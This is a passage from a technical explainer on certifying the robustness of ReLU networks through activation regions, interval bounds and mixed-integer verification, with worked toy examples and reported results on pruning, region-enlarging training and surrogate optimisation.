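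Later results also cast doubt on the idea that small singular values are just noise. In a 2026 paper on pruning, Berlyand, Bourdais, Owhadi and Shmalo applied the Marchenko-Pastur cut-off directly to a large image transformer. With half the weights removed and a short retraining, ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.11% to 82.57%. Removing the smallest weights instead gave a lower accuracy of 81.67%, but they still conclude that the cut-off alone is too coarse for such networks. Their best method uses it only to decide how much to prune in each layer, and then restores the most useful weights.

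### Later work on the condition

Shmalo planned to study data augmentation exhaustively and to repeat the harder task with pruned networks that reach better accuracy, but neither follow-up seems to have appeared. There also seems to be no published test of the full or simplified condition on real data or in more than two dimensions.

The group's later papers are about pruning. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via a Combination of the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution and Regularization* (2025) still cites the 2020 stability paper. The margin check for pruned networks in the 2026 paper by Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues does not replace the doubling condition, because it covers only a single change to the weights, not the rest of training.

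## Checking a prediction against small changes of the input

A prediction at an input x is robust within radius r if every input closer to x than r gets the same prediction. The largest such r is the distance from x to the decision boundary. An attack that finds a differently classified input at distance r proves that this distance is at most r. Proving that it is at least some value requires a certificate, and the activation region around x provides a simple one.

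### The certificate

Inside the region that contains x, every pre-activation and every difference between two outputs has the form a·x + c, so the earlier formula |a·x + c| / ‖a‖ gives the distance from x to the place where it is zero. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, take two minima of this expression:

- d_B, the minimum over all hidden neurons, is the distance to the nearest region boundary.
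- d_D, the minimum over all other classes, uses the predicted class's output minus the other class's output.

The prediction cannot change within distance min(d_B, d_D) of the input, because the network is a single affine function up to distance d_B and that function's decision boundary is d_D away. If d_D is smaller, the nearest point of the decision boundary lies inside the region, so d_D is the exact radius within which the prediction stays the same. If d_B is smaller, it is only a lower bound on that radius, because the slopes may change beyond the region's boundary.

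We can use the diamond network, the two-layer example with absolute values, as a classifier that predicts the class with the larger output, |s| or |t|. At (0.3, 0.1), s = −0.6 and t = 0.2, so the network predicts the class of |s|. In the linear region containing this point, |s| − |t| = (1 − x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 1 − 2x₁.

| Quantity | Value | Length of a | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
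| x₂ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| s | −0.6 | √2 | 0.42 |
| t | 0.2 | √2 | 0.14 |
| \|s\| − \|t\| | 0.4 | 2 | 0.20 |

Here d_B = 0.1 and d_D = 0.2, so the certificate is 0.1. Since s² − t² = (2|x₁| − 1)(2|x₂| − 1), the prediction changes only on the lines where x₁ or x₂ is ½ or −½. The nearest of these is x₁ = ½, so the true radius is 0.2. At (0.4, 0.15), the decision boundary is 0.1 away and the nearest region boundary is 0.15 away, so the certificate gives the exact radius.

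These distances are Euclidean. Many studies instead limit the change in each pixel, which replaces ‖a‖ with the sum of the absolute values of a's entries. At (0.3, 0.1) this lowers the distance for t to 0.2/2 = 0.1 and leaves the certificate at 0.1. Images also have a limited brightness range, which rules out some changes. Accounting for this raised the certificates of Croce and colleagues by 20% on average.

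### Searching the neighbouring regions

The decision boundary inside the starting region gives an upper limit of 0.2, so the true radius lies between 0.1 and 0.2. Looking into the regions beyond the nearest walls narrows this range. From (0.3, 0.1), the search runs as follows:

1. Cross the nearest wall, x₂ = 0, at distance 0.1. The difference |s| − |t| is 1 − 2x₁ there too, so this region has no decision boundary closer than 0.2.
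2. Cross the next wall, t = 0, at distance 0.14. The difference is now 1 − 2x₂, which is zero only on a line 0.4 away.
3. The nearest wall that remains is the diagonal x₁ + x₂ = 0 below the x₁ axis, at distance 0.28. This is beyond the upper limit, so the search stops and the radius is exactly 0.2.

Checking two neighbouring regions was enough because a disc of radius 0.2 around this point meets only three regions. But for an image with 784 pixels, 30 boundaries could cut the ball around x into over a billion regions. Finding the exact radius within which a ReLU network's prediction stays the same is NP-hard in general.

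Croce and colleagues therefore checked at most five neighbours. In networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, trained to have large regions, checking these neighbours raised the average certified radius from 0.22 to 0.29 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.41 on Fashion-MNIST. A method by Wong and Kolter, which encloses all the network's possible outputs over the ball in one convex set, certified average radii of 0.69 and 0.50 for the same networks.

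### Neurons whose sign is fixed

Exact verification tools avoid listing regions. They first calculate a range for each neuron's pre-activation over the whole neighbourhood. If the range excludes zero, the pre-activation's sign is fixed. Such a neuron, called stable, acts as an affine function throughout the neighbourhood. Only the other neurons need a case split.

The simplest way to get the ranges is to apply interval arithmetic layer by layer. In the diamond network, let each input coordinate vary by up to 0.15 around (0.3, 0.1).

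| Neuron | Range | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.15 to 0.45 | Fixed, positive |
| x₂ | −0.05 to 0.25 | Open |
| s | −0.85 to −0.30 | Fixed, negative |
| t | −0.10 to 0.45 | Open |

Two signs are undetermined, which leaves 4 patterns to check instead of 16. The ranges alone do not settle the prediction, since |s| could be as low as 0.30 and |t| as high as 0.45. But these ranges do not account for the fact that |s| is lowest at (0.45, 0.25) and |t| is highest at a different input, (0.45, 0). If t is positive, |s| − |t| = 1 − 2|x₁|, which is at least 0.1. If t is negative, the difference is 1 − 2|x₂|, which is at least 0.5. The prediction therefore holds in the whole box, although the region-based certificate covered only changes up to 0.1.

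Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, describes how a solver automates this for ReLU. A neuron with pre-activation z between L and U gets a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and its output y must satisfy

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − L(1 − a), y ≤ Ua.

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, which is linear except that some variables must be whole numbers. The solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which makes the problem easier but the answer looser. It then fixes the a's at 0 or 1, one by one, where the answer is too loose. If a ReLU neuron's input z ranged from −0.10 to 0.45, as t does, the loose version would allow an output of 0.08 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Narrower ranges shrink this error, and a neuron whose input has a fixed sign needs no a.

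The way a network was trained strongly affects how many signs are fixed. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) examined networks from several robust training methods and proved for many neurons in each network that the sign never changed near a test image. The number of neurons without such a proof grew with the size of the neighbourhood. In one network it rose abruptly when each pixel could change by around 0.1, the limit used in that network's training.

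### Training for larger regions

Croce and colleagues turned their certificate into a training penalty. For each training point they add

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)

to the loss, where γ_B and γ_D are target distances and d_D counts as negative if the network misclassifies the point. With both targets at 0.3, the diamond network's penalty at (0.3, 0.1) is ⅔ + ⅓ = 1 if the prediction is correct, and ⅔ + 1⅔ = 2⅓ if it is wrong. In practice they averaged over many of the nearest boundaries, starting with 10% of the hidden neurons and ending with 2%, so that each update moved more of them.

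The table shows their results for small convolutional networks. Each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on MNIST and up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The robust error is the share of test images for which some allowed change causes a mistake. Attacks give a lower bound on this error, and certificates give an upper bound.

| Training | MNIST test error | MNIST robust error | CIFAR-10 test error | CIFAR-10 robust error |
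|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 74–100% | 24.6% | 91–100% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.8% | 3–100% | 27.0% | 52.5–88.5% |
| Wong and Kolter's method | 1.3% | 4.4% | 38.9% | 46.6–48.0% |
| Larger regions | 1.7% | 6.0% | 34.6% | 57.5–61.0% |
| Larger regions and adversarial examples | 1.2% | 3.6% | 35.4% | 47.9–54.2% |

On MNIST, attacks succeeded on only 3% of images after adversarial training alone, but no certificate could confirm this robustness. Adding the region penalty closed the gap between the error found by attacks and the upper bound given by certificates. On CIFAR-10, training for provable robustness raised ordinary test error by about 10 percentage points.

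Much of the penalty's benefit is that it makes robustness easier to prove. Croce and colleagues retrained their networks with only the d_D term, which pushes away the decision boundary but not the region boundaries. For a ten-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, this reduced the average certified radius from 0.68 to 0.13, while the average size of the smallest successful attack fell only from 1.18 to 1.15. Across six such comparisons, the full penalty always gave a larger certified radius, but neither version consistently required larger attacks.

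Verification also became much faster, because units keep fixed signs near the data when region boundaries are far away. With a limit of two minutes per image, a mixed-integer solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images for an ordinary network and certified at most 1% of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and certified at least 99.3%.

On German traffic signs, the simple certificate gave a network with one hidden layer an exact radius for 99.97% of test images, compared with 1.12% after ordinary training. The share was only 0.2% on MNIST, and close to zero for convolutional networks on every dataset. Exact radii can be used to evaluate attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong method for finding small adversarial changes, overestimated the radius by at least 10% on 18.5% of the traffic signs, and by 235% in the worst case.

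### Fewer regions inside optimisation problems

Engineers use small ReLU networks as surrogates, which are fast substitutes for a slow simulation, and search for the input that gives the best output. The solver uses the same encoding as above but over the whole range of allowed inputs, where few signs are fixed. It must also find the true optimum, while a verifier can stop as soon as a bound proves the prediction safe.

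Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, remove regions after training. They run thousands of sample inputs through the network and pick out neurons that have the same sign on at least 90% of the inputs. If a modest change to a neuron's bias makes its sign constant, they make that change and adjust the next layer's biases to compensate for the average error. They then delete neurons that are now always off and merge neurons whose outputs are nearly proportional. On a random network with two hidden layers, these steps cut the number of regions from 107 to 44.

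In tests on a standard two-input function, the region count was only loosely related to solving time. The networks had five layers of 25 neurons, and some were trained with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

| Network | Average regions | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6,717 | 146.5 s |
| Original, regions reduced | 5,670 | 49.3 s |
| Trained with weight penalty | 8,560 | 10.2 s |
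| Weight penalty, regions reduced | 7,045 | 10.4 s |

The solver was about 14 times faster on the networks with the most regions than on the original ones. Small weights narrow the ranges of the pre-activations, which fixes the signs of more of them and tightens the solver's relaxation. Reducing the number of regions in the penalised networks by 18% saved time only when the solver also received pre-activation ranges computed in advance.

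Plate and colleagues also tested region reduction on a model with three embedded networks, which plans aviation fuel production from biomass, captured carbon dioxide and natural gas. It cut solving time by about 40% for penalised networks with one hidden layer and about 50% for those with two, and costs stayed within 1% of the reference. Two cases became infeasible, most likely because one network slightly overestimated the shares of its products, which must add up to one.

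Tsay changes training to penalise wide ranges and open signs instead of region counts. In networks with three layers of 25 neurons, a penalty on the width of the ranges reduced the number of open signs from 75 to between 32 and 43 on two simple test functions. Solving times fell by up to four orders of magnitude, whereas the deepest networks trained without the penalty had exceeded the 30-minute limit. A weak penalty lowered the test error to between 0.4 and 0.8 times its original value, but one a hundred times stronger raised it by a factor of 3 to 11. Penalising the looseness of the solver's first answer instead almost eliminated that looseness but left the signs open, so the solver still had to split cases.

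### Local complexity and the average slope

Certificates treat one input at a time. Patel and Montúfar look for a link between robustness and local complexity, their density of boundaries around the data. They define the total variation TV as the average length of the output's gradient over the data, again with noise in the biases, and prove that

(L·c / C)·TV − corrections ≤ LC.

L is the number of layers, C is the largest factor by which the layers after any given layer can stretch a change in that layer's output, and c is the height of the noise density at a chosen distance η from its centre. The proof starts from the chain rule, which bounds the length of the output's gradient by C times the sum of the gradient lengths of the neurons in any one layer. Adding these bounds over the layers gives a sum over all neurons. Local complexity is the same sum with each neuron weighted by the noise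 density at its pre-activation.

The inequality is an upper bound on TV. If local complexity, C and the corrections are all small, the function is nearly flat on average around the data, but high local complexity does not imply a steep function.

The corrections matter because a function can be steep far from any boundary. For example, the neuron with weight 2 and bias −6 has its breakpoint at x = 3, so its local complexity is practically zero for data near x = 10, but its slope there is 2. Its pre-activation at x = 10 is 14, so the correction cancels the whole left side unless η is at least 14, in which case c is practically zero.

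Patel and Montúfar wanted to explain why robustness can appear late in training as boundaries move away from the data. In an MNIST network with initial weights twice the usual size, local complexity and TV fell together while adversarial accuracy rose. With the usual initial weights, local complexity still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but TV sometimes increased. They attribute the increase in TV to growth in C, so the inequality still held, but a flatter function cannot explain why those networks became more robust.

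TV averages slopes at the data, so even a small TV gives no protection against an adversary who picks the worst nearby point. However, Patel and Montúfar prove a guarantee for networks with one input. Suppose the data are spread evenly over an interval of length 10, with density 0.1, and the score at some point is above 2. To change the prediction, the score must fall by more than 2 on the way to a nearby point, which adds more than 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to TV. A TV of 0.2 or less therefore rules out adversarial examples around that point, as long as the neighbourhood lies inside the interval.

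With two inputs the argument fails. Let the data fill a square of side 1, and let the score be 1 everywhere except in a square pit of side 0.02, where it falls linearly to −1 at the centre. The slope in the pit is 200, but the pit covers only 0.0004 of the area, so TV is 0.08. Making the pit ten times narrower reduces TV to 0.008, although every point beside the pit is still very close to a wrong prediction. On a line of length 1, a pit of the same depth gives a TV of 4 however narrow it is.
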